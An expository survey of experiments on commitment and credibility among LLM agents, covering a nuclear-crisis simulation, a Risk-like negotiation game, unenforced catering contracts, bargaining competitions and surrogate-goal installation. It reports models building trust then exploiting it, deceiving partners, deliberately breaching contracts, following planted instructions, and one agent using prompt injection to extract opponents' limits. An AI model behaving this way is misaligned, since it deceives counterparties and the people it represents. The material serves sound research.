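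The most useful measure from such an experiment would be the rate of selfish deviations. If telling the model to keep its word brought that rate close to zero in the Diner's Dilemma, a sentence in the prompt would be enough to restrain the model, at least for a single choice when no one argues against keeping the promise. If the rate stayed high, operators would need training, code or outside enforcement even for simple promises.

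## Simulated crises and negotiations over many turns

Reputation can substitute for a binding commitment when an agent expects to meet the same counterparty again, but it works best when neither side knows which deal will be the last. Suppose an honest deal earns an agent 10, while cheating earns 25 and ends the relationship. An agent that knows which deal is last does best by cheating only in that one, since each honest deal before it adds 10. But a counterparty that works this out will refuse the last deal. The deal before it then becomes the last, and the same reasoning rules out every deal back to the first.

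Longer simulations give agents time to build reputations and to exploit them.

### A nuclear crisis with public signals and private moves

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself.

On every turn, an agent assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then separately chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action. It could also issue a conditional threat. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The agents saw only descriptions of the actions, not the scores Payne gave them: 0 for a return to the starting positions, 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for a nuclear attack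 on the enemy's capital and cities.

Both sides moved at the same time, and the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory. Neither saw the other's signal until the following turn, when it appeared next to the action the other side had taken. A signal could therefore influence the opponent only on later turns, through a record that showed each agent its opponent's last five turns and kept major nuclear deceptions for longer.

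Payne counted a signal as matched if the action came within 50 points of it.

| Model | Matched its signal | Fell short of it | Exceeded it | Games with explicit reasoning about commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 10.5% | 17.8% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 14.8% | 9.9% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 25.8% | 24.2% | 71% |

Gemini's agents reasoned about commitment in more games than GPT-5.2's did, but their actions matched their signals far less often.

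Payne breaks down the results by level of escalation only for Claude. At low levels (below 200), Claude matched its signal 84% of the time, fell short 13% of the time and exceeded it 3% of the time. At middle levels (200 to 500), it matched its signal only 27% of the time and exceeded it 70% of the time. Above 500, it matched 40% of the time and exceeded 60% of the time. In one game, Claude signaled that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) and then threatened to destroy the enemy's major cities (850).

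The scoring exaggerates this contrast. Low-level options have similar scores, so an agent that announced military exercises (40) and launched a full-scale assault (80) would count as keeping its word. Above 175, nearly every step up or down counts as a mismatch. Payne also seems to have sorted the turns by the action taken. Few signals can be higher than an action near the top of the scale, so in most mismatches there the action will exceed the signal, whatever the agent intended.

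### How agents gained and lost credibility

Payne interprets Claude's pattern as a deliberate strategy of building trust when stakes are low and exploiting it when they are high. After an agent's actions have matched its signals several times in a row, its opponent predicts that the next action will also be close to the signal, and prepares for that. If the agent then acts far more aggressively than it signaled, it gains territory because the opponent's response was too mild.

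Opponents rated Claude's signals as highly credible 51% of the time, compared with 21% for Gemini's. Claude won all six of its games against other models in scenarios without a deadline. Its opponents could see its earlier deviations in the record but did not adjust to them. They should have checked how Claude had behaved at comparable stakes, where its actions had mostly exceeded its signals.

In scenarios without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signaled restraint and followed through, and it lost all four of its games against other models. Its reputation for restraint hurt it because opponents believed its peaceful signals but not its threats. As in the game of chicken, each time it held back, opponents had more reason to think escalating was safe. Claude's agent wrote in one game that GPT-5.2's "own repeated de-escalation undermines their deterrent threats."

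The threats were also often vague. In one, GPT-5.2 warned that it would respond to further advances or nuclear use "with appropriate measures". By then, Claude was already using nuclear weapons, while GPT-5.2 had only said that it was considering them. A threat that names no punishment commits the agent to very little, because almost any response would fulfil it.

When the scenario set a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games. In one of them, it mostly did less than it signaled for 18 turns. On turn 19 of 20, it signaled a campaign of several nuclear strikes and chose that action. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of not following through. An accident built into the simulation then turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war.

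Payne says that GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation, but leaves open whether it did so intentionally. The model's printed reasoning for that turn is about losing territory with almost no time left, which would explain the choice without any long-term plan to deceive. Either way, Gemini had seen how GPT-5.2 behaved when another turn was always coming, which was a poor guide to what it would do when there wasn't one.

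The accidents also made the record less reliable. Whenever an agent chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the simulation would replace it with a more extreme one. Only the affected agent learned that the change was accidental. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no agent told its opponent that an escalation was accidental. The opponent saw what looked like a broken signal and usually put it down to bad faith.

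### Threats and escalation

The agents issued 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27%) and held steady or escalated after the other 208. Nuclear strikes worked no better as a deterrent, with opponents de-escalating after only 4 of 28.

Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The figures for conditional threats don't quite establish this, because they combine opponents who escalated with those who stayed where they were. If an agent threatens to retaliate against any further advance and the opponent stops advancing, the threat has worked, but Payne counts it as a failure. Payne also doesn't compare turns that included threats with similar turns that didn't.

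GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often did not carry them out, while Claude made 34 and acted on them more consistently. Yet opponents de-escalated after 27% of GPT-5.2's threats and 29% of Claude's. Claude's better record changed how opponents described it but did not make them noticeably more likely to back down.

Payne also argues that high mutual credibility sped up conflict. When Claude played a copy of itself, both sides rated each other as highly credible, used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and finished the game by turn 7. Each side believed the other's threats and responded by escalating first. Credible threats could plausibly backfire this way, but the comparison rests on three self-play games. The two GPT-5.2 agents also trusted each other's signals, but their game lasted the full 40 turns. The two Gemini agents distrusted each other and reached the nuclear level on turn 1.

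The rules gave the agents little reason to give in. The less aggressive side lost territory automatically, and nobody suffered the real consequences of a nuclear war. No agent chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The prompts also discouraged concessions. One scenario included a warning that the country would lose its allies if it looked weak, and another included the claim that survival required "decisive nuclear action". The profile of one of the two leaders described him as unpredictable, so Gemini was partly responding to its briefing when it described unpredictability as a strategic asset.

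The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories from the open-ended ones, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how an agent can build a reputation and then act against it than of how often agents would do this elsewhere.

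### Deals in a conquest game

Payne's agents could threaten each other but had no separate stage for negotiating deals. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a game around such deals. Four players compete for territory on a small map, as in the board game *Risk*, and each has a secret goal of controlling two of the four regions. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages with one opponent. Players can agree not to attack each other, to share information, or to send troops to each other's territories. Players are told in the rules that deals are not binding.

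In 82 games between agents running on six models, negotiations ended in a deal 94.0% of the time. O'Neill and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to extract the terms of each deal, then used a program to check them against the players' later actions. The agents kept 70.2% of their agreements. Human players who started from the same positions against three agents kept 65.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

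Players could keep some of these agreements without changing their plans. For example, a player might promise not to attack a neighbor it already had no plans to attack. The 70.2% figure therefore doesn't show how often a promise changed what an agent did.

An agent can keep its agreements and still deceive its partner, for example by carrying out every term of a deal while hiding that it needs the partner's territory to win. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7% of its agreements, more than the mixed group of agents, but it deceived its partner in 31.2% of its negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the group.

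O'Neill and colleagues then added a short instruction to one player's prompt and ran 162 games with each version.

| Added instruction | Negotiations with deception | Agreements kept | Negotiations ending in a deal | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 70.6% | 93.9% | 22.2% |
| Keep to one alliance partner | 7.4% | 77.0% | 89.9% | 16.7% |
| Propose deals that favor you | 30.3% | 63.9% | 95.1% | 30.9% |
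| Use deception when necessary | 83.0% | 62.2% | 93.8% | 32.7% |

One sentence in the most deceptive agent's prompt quadrupled its rate of deception. Its opponents could not read that sentence, and they made deals with the agent just as often as before. The agent won about 50% more games. Reputation does not seem to have disciplined the players, since it should have made deals harder for this agent to get.

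The design of the game made it easy to escape a bad reputation. Conversations were private, and players saw only the actions they took or that targeted them, so a victim might know about a betrayal while the other players did not. Each player had only about eight turns per game, and nothing carried over to the next.

A betrayed player could still renew an alliance with its betrayer. In one game that O'Neill and colleagues trace, the Yellow player allied with both Blue and Green, then persuaded Blue to attack Green. Blue later betrayed Yellow, who pretended to forgive it, renewed the alliance and accepted Blue's troops. On turn 17, Yellow betrayed Blue and won. O'Neill and colleagues do not report how often betrayed players retaliated or made peace, so this game shows only that a betrayal need not end an alliance. Yellow's final betrayal also fits the logic of the last deal, since Yellow no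 longer needed Blue's trust once it could win.

### Contracts that nobody enforces

In most negotiation experiments, the game ends when the agents reach an agreement, so none of them gets a chance to break it. This holds even when agents have a history with each other. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), the same agents negotiate several times and carry trust from one game into the next, but the first proposal to win enough votes becomes the outcome.

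Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, also tested what happens after the agreement. In their simulation, a customer and a supplier have an 11-week catering contract, with payments and deliveries in alternate weeks. Nobody enforces the contract, and the parties cannot renegotiate it. To study how agents carry out a contract separately from how they bargain, Sajja and colleagues gave agents ready-made contracts and paired them with a program that kept to the contract until the agent broke it.

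GPT-5.6 Sol, playing the customer, breached the contract in 90% of games. It typically withheld the final payment after all the food had arrived, when the supplier had nothing left to withhold and the agent lost nothing by cheating. Agents playing the supplier breached less often: Claude Opus 5 in 42% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%. A program that tried to comply breached the contract in only 2.8% of games, because of bad luck with prices and deliveries.

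Agents broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so difficulty doesn't explain the breaches. In a preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning, 93.6% of the customers' breaches and 55.6% of the suppliers' were deliberate.

Sajja and colleagues instructed the agents to maximize their own payoff, as in the announcement games. They also tried telling agents not to be the first to breach, or that the parties would deal with each other again, and breach rates fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. This is close to an experiment that changes only the instruction, which the announcement games lacked. It suggests that a sentence in the prompt can restrain a model quite well, at least when nobody argues against it.

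However, the sentence substantially reduces the operator's payoff. With both additions, customers' payoffs fell to roughly what the complying program earned, and suppliers' fell well below that. An operator would have a reason to leave the sentence out, and a counterparty who can't see the prompt would have a reason to suspect the operator had done so.

Evidence from deals over real goods is scarcer. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes Project Deal, an experiment in which about seventy Anthropic employees had Claude agents buy and sell on their behalf. The agents closed 186 deals worth over $4,000, but the employees kept these promises by meeting to exchange the goods. As colleagues, they would also see each other again at work.

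### Final offers

A final offer is a small commitment to walk away rather than improve the terms. If the other side believes the bargainer will walk away, it should accept anything better than no deal.

Erdogan and colleagues tested a case in which the rules made the offer final. A buyer and a seller took turns naming a price, and the last message could only accept or reject. With a limit of two messages, whoever went first made the only offer. When each side knew what the item was worth to the other, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the gains in completed deals if they went first and 0.4% if they went second.

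With six messages, those shares moved to 74.5% and 32.6%. The first mover still had the last offer, in the fifth message, but many pairs settled before then. GPT-5.1 agents held out for that last offer in 56.7% of negotiations, and about three-quarters of these offers demanded a larger share than the agent's previous one. The agents evidently recognized the power of making an offer when the other side could not make a counteroffer.

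Calling an offer final in a message is a much weaker commitment. In a transcript from *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), two agents are dividing $100, and one demands $43, adding, "This is my final ask." Its user had instructed it to bluff and to fall back to $41 if the bluff failed, and the agent wrote this plan in its private notes.

The other agent could not see those notes, but it knew that its opponent had already backed out of agreements at $40 and $41. It still considered the new demand, and asked its own user whether to hold at $42 or accept $43 at once to avoid the risk that the opponent would change its mind again. In this one exchange, the opponent's record of broken agreements gave it some leverage, so unreliability does not always hurt a bargainer.

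### Prompts written before the bargaining

An operator could try to make an agent hold firm by fixing its instructions in advance. The agent would then be like Schelling's messenger, who is too far from home to receive new orders. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of prewritten prompts, a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries each wrote a prompt for a negotiating agent. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini and held about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease or a job offer.

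The participants could not change their prompts during the final round, so the instructions were fixed. But opponents saw only the agents' messages, and an agent whose prompt ruled out any price below $80 could send the same messages as one whose prompt only told it to claim that limit. The agents also met in single encounters, so no one could learn from experience which agents' stated limits were real.

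Opponents did respond to the style that a prompt produced. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals but got less out of each one, while agents with more dominant prompts got more when they reached a deal. This shows that assertive language can win better terms, but not that opponents recognized a commitment. Vaccaro and colleagues did not measure whether agents stuck to their stated limits or whether opponents believed them, and their simulations ended with a deal or a walkout.

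One participant used prompt injection, slipping commands into its messages that got opponents to reveal their bargaining positions. It then pressed for terms at the limit it had discovered, and it claimed more value than any other agent. Visible instructions help a bargainer only if they commit it to a favorable demand, and these opponents revealed how far they would concede. The agent with the best overall results had safeguards against such leaks, but because of them its opponents could not have verified any commitment in its prompt.

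An opponent also cannot assume that a limit in the prompt will hold. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models as negotiators with limits set by the people they represented. When those people tightened a limit partway through, 15% of the agreements reached afterward violated it, mostly because they met only the old limit. When the other side's message contained a planted instruction, agents followed it in 5% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. So even an opponent who correctly guessed that an agent had orders to stand firm would often have had good reason to keep pushing.

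## Experiments that install a disposition by prompt, fine-tuning or scaffold

An operator who doesn't want to rely on a prompt could instead install a disposition by fine-tuning the model or through the scaffold. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) used all three methods to make a model react to a harmless threat as if it were a harmful one, and measured how precisely each method produced this disposition.

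### Surrogate goals

Alice wants her competitor Bob to leave the local market. She tells Bob's agent that unless he leaves, she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. If the agent refuses and she goes ahead, Bob suffers the damage and Alice has wasted her money.

Bob can prepare for this by giving his agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that Bob doesn't care about and that is meant to draw threats away from what he does care about. Here, he makes the agent treat a threat to burn $100 just as it treats a threat to spend $100 on attacking him. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This costs her the same and works equally often, but if the agent refuses, Bob loses nothing.

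Suppose leaving the market costs Bob $300 and earns Alice $300, the advertisements would do $500 of damage, and Alice always carries out a threat that fails.

| Alice's threat | Chance that the agent gives in | Alice's average result | Bob's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run advertisements | 40% | 0.4 × 300 − 0.6 × 100 = 60 | −0.4 × 300 − 0.6 × 500 = −420 |
| Burn $100 | 40% | 60 | −0.4 × 300 = −120 |
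| Burn $100 | 30% | 0.3 × 300 − 0.7 × 100 = 20 | −90 |

If the agent gives in to either threat 40% of the time, Bob is $300 better off on average and Alice is no worse off. If it gives in to the burning threat only 30% of the time, Alice does better by threatening advertisements, and Bob is back at −$420. The agent's rate of giving in to the burning threat therefore has to be quite close to its usual rate.

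If the match is exact, Alice has no reason to prefer either threat. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni's 2026 plan from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes agents that care slightly more about the surrogate goal, which would break the tie. In the example, a rate of 41% would raise Alice's result from burning to 64 and cost Bob only $3 more. Oesterheld and colleagues aimed for an exact match, partly because they thought it was harder to achieve.

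The surrogate goal counts as a commitment because Bob will be tempted to withdraw it as soon as someone uses it in a threat. Once Alice has threatened to burn $100, he would do best to let her burn it. But if she expects him to tell his agent to let her, she will threaten to run the advertisements instead.

Bob could also commit his agent never to give in to threats, but unlike a surrogate goal, that would make Alice worse off. He could pay her not to threaten him, but then he would have to work out how much her threats are worth. With a surrogate goal, he only has to copy what his agent would have done anyway.

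According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann first published the idea in 2017. Baumann's example, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, is an agent that cares strongly about preventing any platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across from existing. Such spheres practically never occur, so the goal would not distract the agent from its ordinary work. Baumann also suggests a "dormant" version that matters only when somebody makes a threat. Oesterheld and colleagues used this version because they wanted the agent to ignore the burning of money unless someone made a threat.

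### Four ways to install the disposition

The first method adds instructions to the system prompt. They explain what surrogate goals are, tell the model to treat a threat to burn $1,000 like a threat to spend $1,000 on harming the user, and say that these instructions take precedence over the usual ones. They also include labeled examples, so that the model can distinguish a threat to burn savings from a report that mail containing money is on fire.

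The prompt contains no examples of complete responses, because correctness depends on how often the model gives a particular response. If a model normally gives in to a certain threat a quarter of the time, a single example can't show it how often to give in, and another model might need a different frequency.

*A scaffold with three calls.* The second method divides the work among separate calls to the model:

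1. *Detection.* The model decides whether the text contains a threat by someone to burn their own money.
2. *Translation.* If it does, the model rewrites the text so that the person instead threatens to spend the same amount on something harmful. Everything else stays the same.
3. *Response.* The model receives the rewritten text, or the original if there was no such threat, and decides whether to give in.

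The scaffold then applies the decision to the original threat.

Each call has its own context, the text the model receives as input. The third call's context mentions neither surrogate goals nor burning money. If the first two calls work perfectly, the agent will give in at its usual rate, because the model is responding to an ordinary threat.

A single long context would provide no such guarantee. The model could still infer that the real threat was to burn money, which would not hurt the user, and refuse. The explanation of surrogate goals might also change the model's decision by making it write more like a game theory text. Separate contexts hide what the real threat is, which would give the model a reason to go back on the commitment.

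Oesterheld and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to act as the translator in the second step of the same scaffold. They used 71 pairs of threats for training and 30 for testing.

*End-to-end fine-tuning.* The last method trains the model to handle a threat to burn money in one call. The experimenters recorded a model's reasoning and decision in response to an ordinary threat, then trained the model to produce the same text for the matching money-burning threat. In two of the three main versions, the training responses never mentioned surrogate goals. The experimenters thought this might confuse the model, but the method worked surprisingly well.

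The training data also included ordinary threats, so that the model would keep responding to them as before, and pointless threats, which the model had to refuse. Training on the model's own responses worked better than training on responses from the more powerful GPT-4.

### How the experiment measured success

The test used 101 scenarios drafted by GPT-4. People reviewed them twice and had to correct most of them. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory, and threatens either to spread damaging rumors about him or to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

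The experimenters sampled each model 20 times per scenario to estimate how often it gave in. For end-to-end fine-tuning, they trained on 69 scenarios and tested on 32.

The experimenters first had to change how the models normally reacted to threats. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in. Such a model would pass the test without any surrogate goal, since its rate of giving in would be 0% for both kinds of threat. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. The experimenters therefore wrote a standard prompt that told every model to give in to highly effective threats and ignore harmless ones.

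For each scenario, let *p* be the original model's probability of giving in to the ordinary threat, and *q* the modified model's probability of giving in to the threat to burn money. The error is the average of (*q* − *p*)² over all scenarios. An error of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of √0.001 ≈ 0.032, or about 3 percentage points.

Because the differences are squared, a few large ones can dominate the average. An error of 0.001 could mean that 99 out of 100 scenarios match perfectly and the last is off by about 32 percentage points. The measure also counts errors in both directions equally, although their consequences for Bob differ. Giving in too often only means that Bob makes more concessions, but Alice returns to harmful threats if the agent gives in too rarely.

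Oesterheld and colleagues also corrected for chance. If two identical models each give in half the time, their observed rates will usually differ when each is sampled 20 times. The squared difference would average 0.5 × 0.5/20 + 0.5 × 0.5/20 = 0.025, equivalent to a gap of about 16 percentage points. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this noise, so the corrected error can be slightly negative when the two rates are very close.

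### Precision

End-to-end fine-tuning matched the original behavior best, the scaffold came a close second, and the plain prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning and the scaffold also left the response to ordinary threats almost unchanged, while the plain prompt altered it. Alice will compare her chances of success with each threat, so a method that changes either chance can change her choice.

The evidence that fine-tuning works better than the scaffold is weaker than the evidence that the prompt works poorly. The experimenters fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. When they ran the three-call scaffold on that model, the model refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results. The scaffold's good results come from other models, so the experiment doesn't provide a clean comparison of the two methods on the same model.

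The standard prompt may also have put the plain prompt at a disadvantage. One of the standard prompt's examples of a threat to ignore is an agent that says it will "waste my resources on useless actions", which describes burning money fairly well. The plain prompt had to override this example in the same context. The scaffold's third call did not have this conflict because its input did not include the threat to burn money.

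An operator who wrote both sets of instructions together could probably do better. But most useful agents will have some reason to ignore harmless threats, so some conflict would remain. Fine-tuning overcame the conflict, since in two versions the trained model received the standard prompt without instructions about surrogate goals.

### Side effects

An agent with this surrogate goal should not start trying to save money from burning when nobody is making a threat. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn but there was no threat. In 950 of them the fire would be an accident, and in the other 266 somebody planned to burn the money, often as performance art.

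| Method | Match with the response to ordinary threats | Change in behavior when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Much worse than the others | A little over 5 percentage points with written reasoning, over 10 without |
| Three-call scaffold | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
| End-to-end fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |

The scaffold did best because it passes the text on unchanged when the first call finds no threat to burn money. Its remaining errors presumably come mostly from false alarms.

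The fine-tuning figure comes from models that also received the plain prompt, so training alone may not have caused the whole change. The training examples were all threats, so nothing in them taught the model to leave other fires alone. Adding ordinary scenarios to the training data would be an obvious remedy.

The plain prompt also had the least predictable effects on unrelated tasks. Claude 3 Opus scored much lower on tests of general ability, mostly because it refused to answer more questions. GPT-4's scores did not fall, but it refused far more often to say whether it agreed with statements about its goals and personality. Fine-tuning and the scaffold had little or no effect on the ability tests.

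Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that the results favor the scaffold overall. Its advantage might shrink in more complicated situations. Their agents could only give in or refuse, so a decision about the translated threat applied directly to the real one. If an agent could also answer a smear campaign with its own advertisements, it would be unclear which response to burning money corresponds to that. A threat to smear Bob might also draw in a third party who would have no reason to react to a threat to burn money.

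### Newer models and later work

The paper appeared in April 2026, but its authors fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and the other models they name, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are from the same period. The result for the plain prompt is the most likely to be out of date. When Sajja and colleagues tested catering contracts on much newer models, short instructions greatly reduced how often agents broke them.

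The argument for separate contexts has probably held up better. A more capable model should follow the instructions more accurately, but it should also more easily infer that burning money doesn't hurt its user.

A later paper develops the theory behind surrogate goals. They are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to the way parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with a game of chicken:

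| Outcome | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| One goes straight, the other swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Both go straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons as before for swerving or going straight and should play the new game in the same way. No outcome is worse for either of them. They can agree to the change even if each expects the other to swerve. A surrogate goal likewise reduces the damage from a failed threat without changing how often threats succeed.

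However, the players can get the new payoffs only by making binding promises, including promises to pay each other after certain outcomes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume the players can make such promises, and their experiments use randomly generated games, not language models.

DiGiovanni plans to test whether current models make irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, starting with simple conversations and moving on to negotiations in which agents delegate to other agents. Informal trials suggest that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even after reading a lot about them. This weakness would matter less for the three-call scaffold, because the model doesn't have to understand the idea when it makes the final decision.

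### Training agents to be self-interested or moral

A surrogate goal concerns only one narrow kind of threat. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tried to install a general tendency to be self-interested or moral. They trained GPT-4o on a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before replying. If the first player cooperates, the second player's choice resembles deciding whether to keep a promise after the other side has done its part.

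In one training example, both players get 81 if they cooperate and 38 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other gets 34. The self-interested agent's beliefs about others come from an earlier experiment, whose participants expected on average that 28% of second players would repay cooperation and 11% would cooperate after a defection. It makes two calculations:

- As second player, it defects after the other player has cooperated, because 90 is more than 81.
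- As first player, it expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72 from defecting, so it cooperates.

The moral agent weighs this expected payoff equally with what it would get if the other player used the same strategy. If both always cooperate first and repay cooperation, each gets 81. If both cooperate first but exploit cooperation, each gets 90 in one role and 34 in the other, an average of 62. Exploiting cooperation would gain the agent only about 1.5 points on average against the people it expects to meet, so it repays cooperation.

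Lu and colleagues wrote 400 such examples for each type of agent, with different payoffs and the reasoning spelled out. They tested the trained models on the same game and on two others that the training did not include. In the trust game, one player invests money and the other either returns a share or keeps it all. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes an equal or unequal split, and the other accepts or rejects it. Rejection leaves both players with only 10 points.

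| Agent | Repaid cooperation | Returned money in the trust game | Accepted the offer in the ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-4o | 98% | 95% | 92% |
| Prompted to be self-interested | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Fine-tuned to be self-interested | 0% | 55% | 56% |
| Prompted to be moral | 99% | 99% | 52% |
| Fine-tuned to be moral | 89% | 88% | 49% |
| Untrained o3-mini | 1% | 0% | 100% |
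| Human participants | 31% | 33% | 91% |

In the training game, the prompt did not make GPT-4o exploit cooperation, while fine-tuning made it do so every time. But the prompt only described the agent's character and did not say how to choose a move. The model also had to answer in at most 20 characters, which left no room for written reasoning.

OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model that reasons before answering, made almost perfectly selfish choices without any further training. GPT-5 also pursued its own payoff in the announcement games when the prompt told it to. The prompt's failure may therefore be specific to GPT-4o.

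The training did not produce a consistently self-interested agent. Keeping the money always pays more in the trust game, yet the agent returned a share 55% of the time. A version without cues about the agent's identity did so only 9% of the time. In the ultimatum game, a self-interested agent would have accepted every offer, since even the worst one gave it 15 points. The trained agent rejected that offer in every session and received 10 points instead.

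Even in the training game, the model seems to have learned a pattern instead of a goal. It almost always cooperated as first player, including in one case where its stated beliefs implied an average payoff of 27.5 from cooperating and about 50 from defecting. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too many examples in which cooperating first was correct.

The moral agent provides better evidence that training can install a rule, because it cooperated less when its rule stopped favoring cooperation. In one set of payoffs, each player got 45 for mutual cooperation, but a player who exploited the other got 90 and left the other with 10. If everyone followed the same strategy, exploiting would bring an average of 50, so the moral rule didn't favor cooperating in return. With these payoffs, the trained agent cooperated in return only 32% of the time, compared with 100% for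 the other five sets. Untrained GPT-4o did so 90% of the time with the same payoffs. The trained agent's high rate of cooperation is weak evidence, because untrained GPT-4o cooperated even more.

### How far the training carried over

Lu and colleagues also tested the agents on questions about self-driving cars and in a pricing game. They asked how willing an agent would be, on a scale from 0 to 100, to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians.

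The self-interested agent answered 87.5 on average if the other passenger was a coworker and 20 if it was a family member. The moral agent answered 67 and 66, close to untrained GPT-4o's 71 and 66. Training clearly affected the self-interested agent, but its answers don't look much like self-interest. Its willingness to buy a car that protected its passengers at all costs was zero with a family member on board.

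In the pricing game, two copies of an agent ran competing firms for 300 rounds. Under normal competition the price would be about 1.47, and a monopolist would charge about 1.93. The experimenters used one prompt that stressed long-run profit and another that encouraged exploration and pointed out that undercutting a competitor increases sales. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds of three runs.

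| Agent | Prompt stressing long-run profit | Prompt encouraging competition |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Fine-tuned to be self-interested | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Fine-tuned to be moral | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The moral training lowered prices under both prompts, so some of its effect carried over to a very different task. It also reduced the prompt's influence, but changing the prompt still moved the moral agent's price by 0.20, as much as the training did under the first prompt. An operator could therefore advertise an agent's moderate training and still raise its prices with a few sentences in the prompt that customers never see.

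The training also changed behavior unrelated to games. The fine-tuned model became much better at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, while its factual accuracy hardly changed. This side effect is welcome, but it shows that fine-tuning on 400 economics examples can change a model in ways the examples don't suggest.

### Why the threatener has to believe it

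A surrogate goal works only if Alice believes the agent has it, and neither experiment tested whether a threatener would. In Oesterheld and colleagues' scenarios, the text specified which threat the agent received, so no threatener had to choose between burning money and causing harm.

As Baumann points out, a threatener chooses what to threaten based on what it believes the agent cares about. If Bob installs the surrogate goal but Alice doesn't believe him, she threatens to run the advertisements and he is no better off. If he only pretends to have installed it and she believes him, she threatens to burn her money, his agent ignores her, and he loses nothing. Because Bob would gain from making the claim whether or not it is true, the claim alone is cheap talk.

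In the example with Alice and Bob, the surrogate goal fails to redirect Alice's threat if she has even a little doubt that the goal is real. Let *r* be Alice's probability that it is real, and suppose that an agent without it would never give in to a threat to burn money. Threatening to burn $100 then brings her 60*r* − 100(1 − *r*) = 160*r* − 100 on average. She expects 60 from threatening to run advertisements, which is more unless *r* = 1. In the game of chicken in the first section, by contrast, a commitment worked if the other driver thought it more than one-third likely to be real.

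Bob can make up for some of Alice's doubt by having the agent give in more often. If it gave in to burning threats 50% of the time instead of 40%, Alice would get 100 when the surrogate goal was real, and she would prefer to burn money if she was more than 80% sure it was real. But Bob's average loss would rise from $120 to $150. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes a similar trade-off when the threatener knows something that Bob doesn't, such as how much each threat would cost to carry out.

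Baumann also identifies a conflict between making a disposition credible and keeping its side effects small. People usually learn what an agent cares about by watching what it does. An agent that often spent money to stop banknotes from burning would convince Alice but waste Bob's resources. The scaffold changed ordinary behavior the least, so it would also give Alice the least evidence that it existed.

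An outsider could learn something from the agent's reactions to actual threats, but not much from a single reaction. An agent that gives in 40% of the time will refuse most threats, so one refusal proves little. Even in 20 independent trials, it could easily give in from 4 to 12 times. The experimenters could repeat a scenario 20 times with a fresh copy of the agent each time, which an outsider in a real dispute usually can't do.

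Baumann notes that an agent that already has a surrogate goal has good reason to keep it secret, because others could use it to make threats. Announcing the goal before adopting it is therefore easier, but the other party then has to believe that the agent will go through with it.

DiGiovanni raises a related concern about the order of commitments. If Bob's agent fixes its demands first and adopts the surrogate goal later, it may demand more than it otherwise would, because it expects failed threats to be harmless. Other parties might then refuse to cooperate. If it adopts the surrogate goal first, it has a reason to avoid those threats when it sets its demands.

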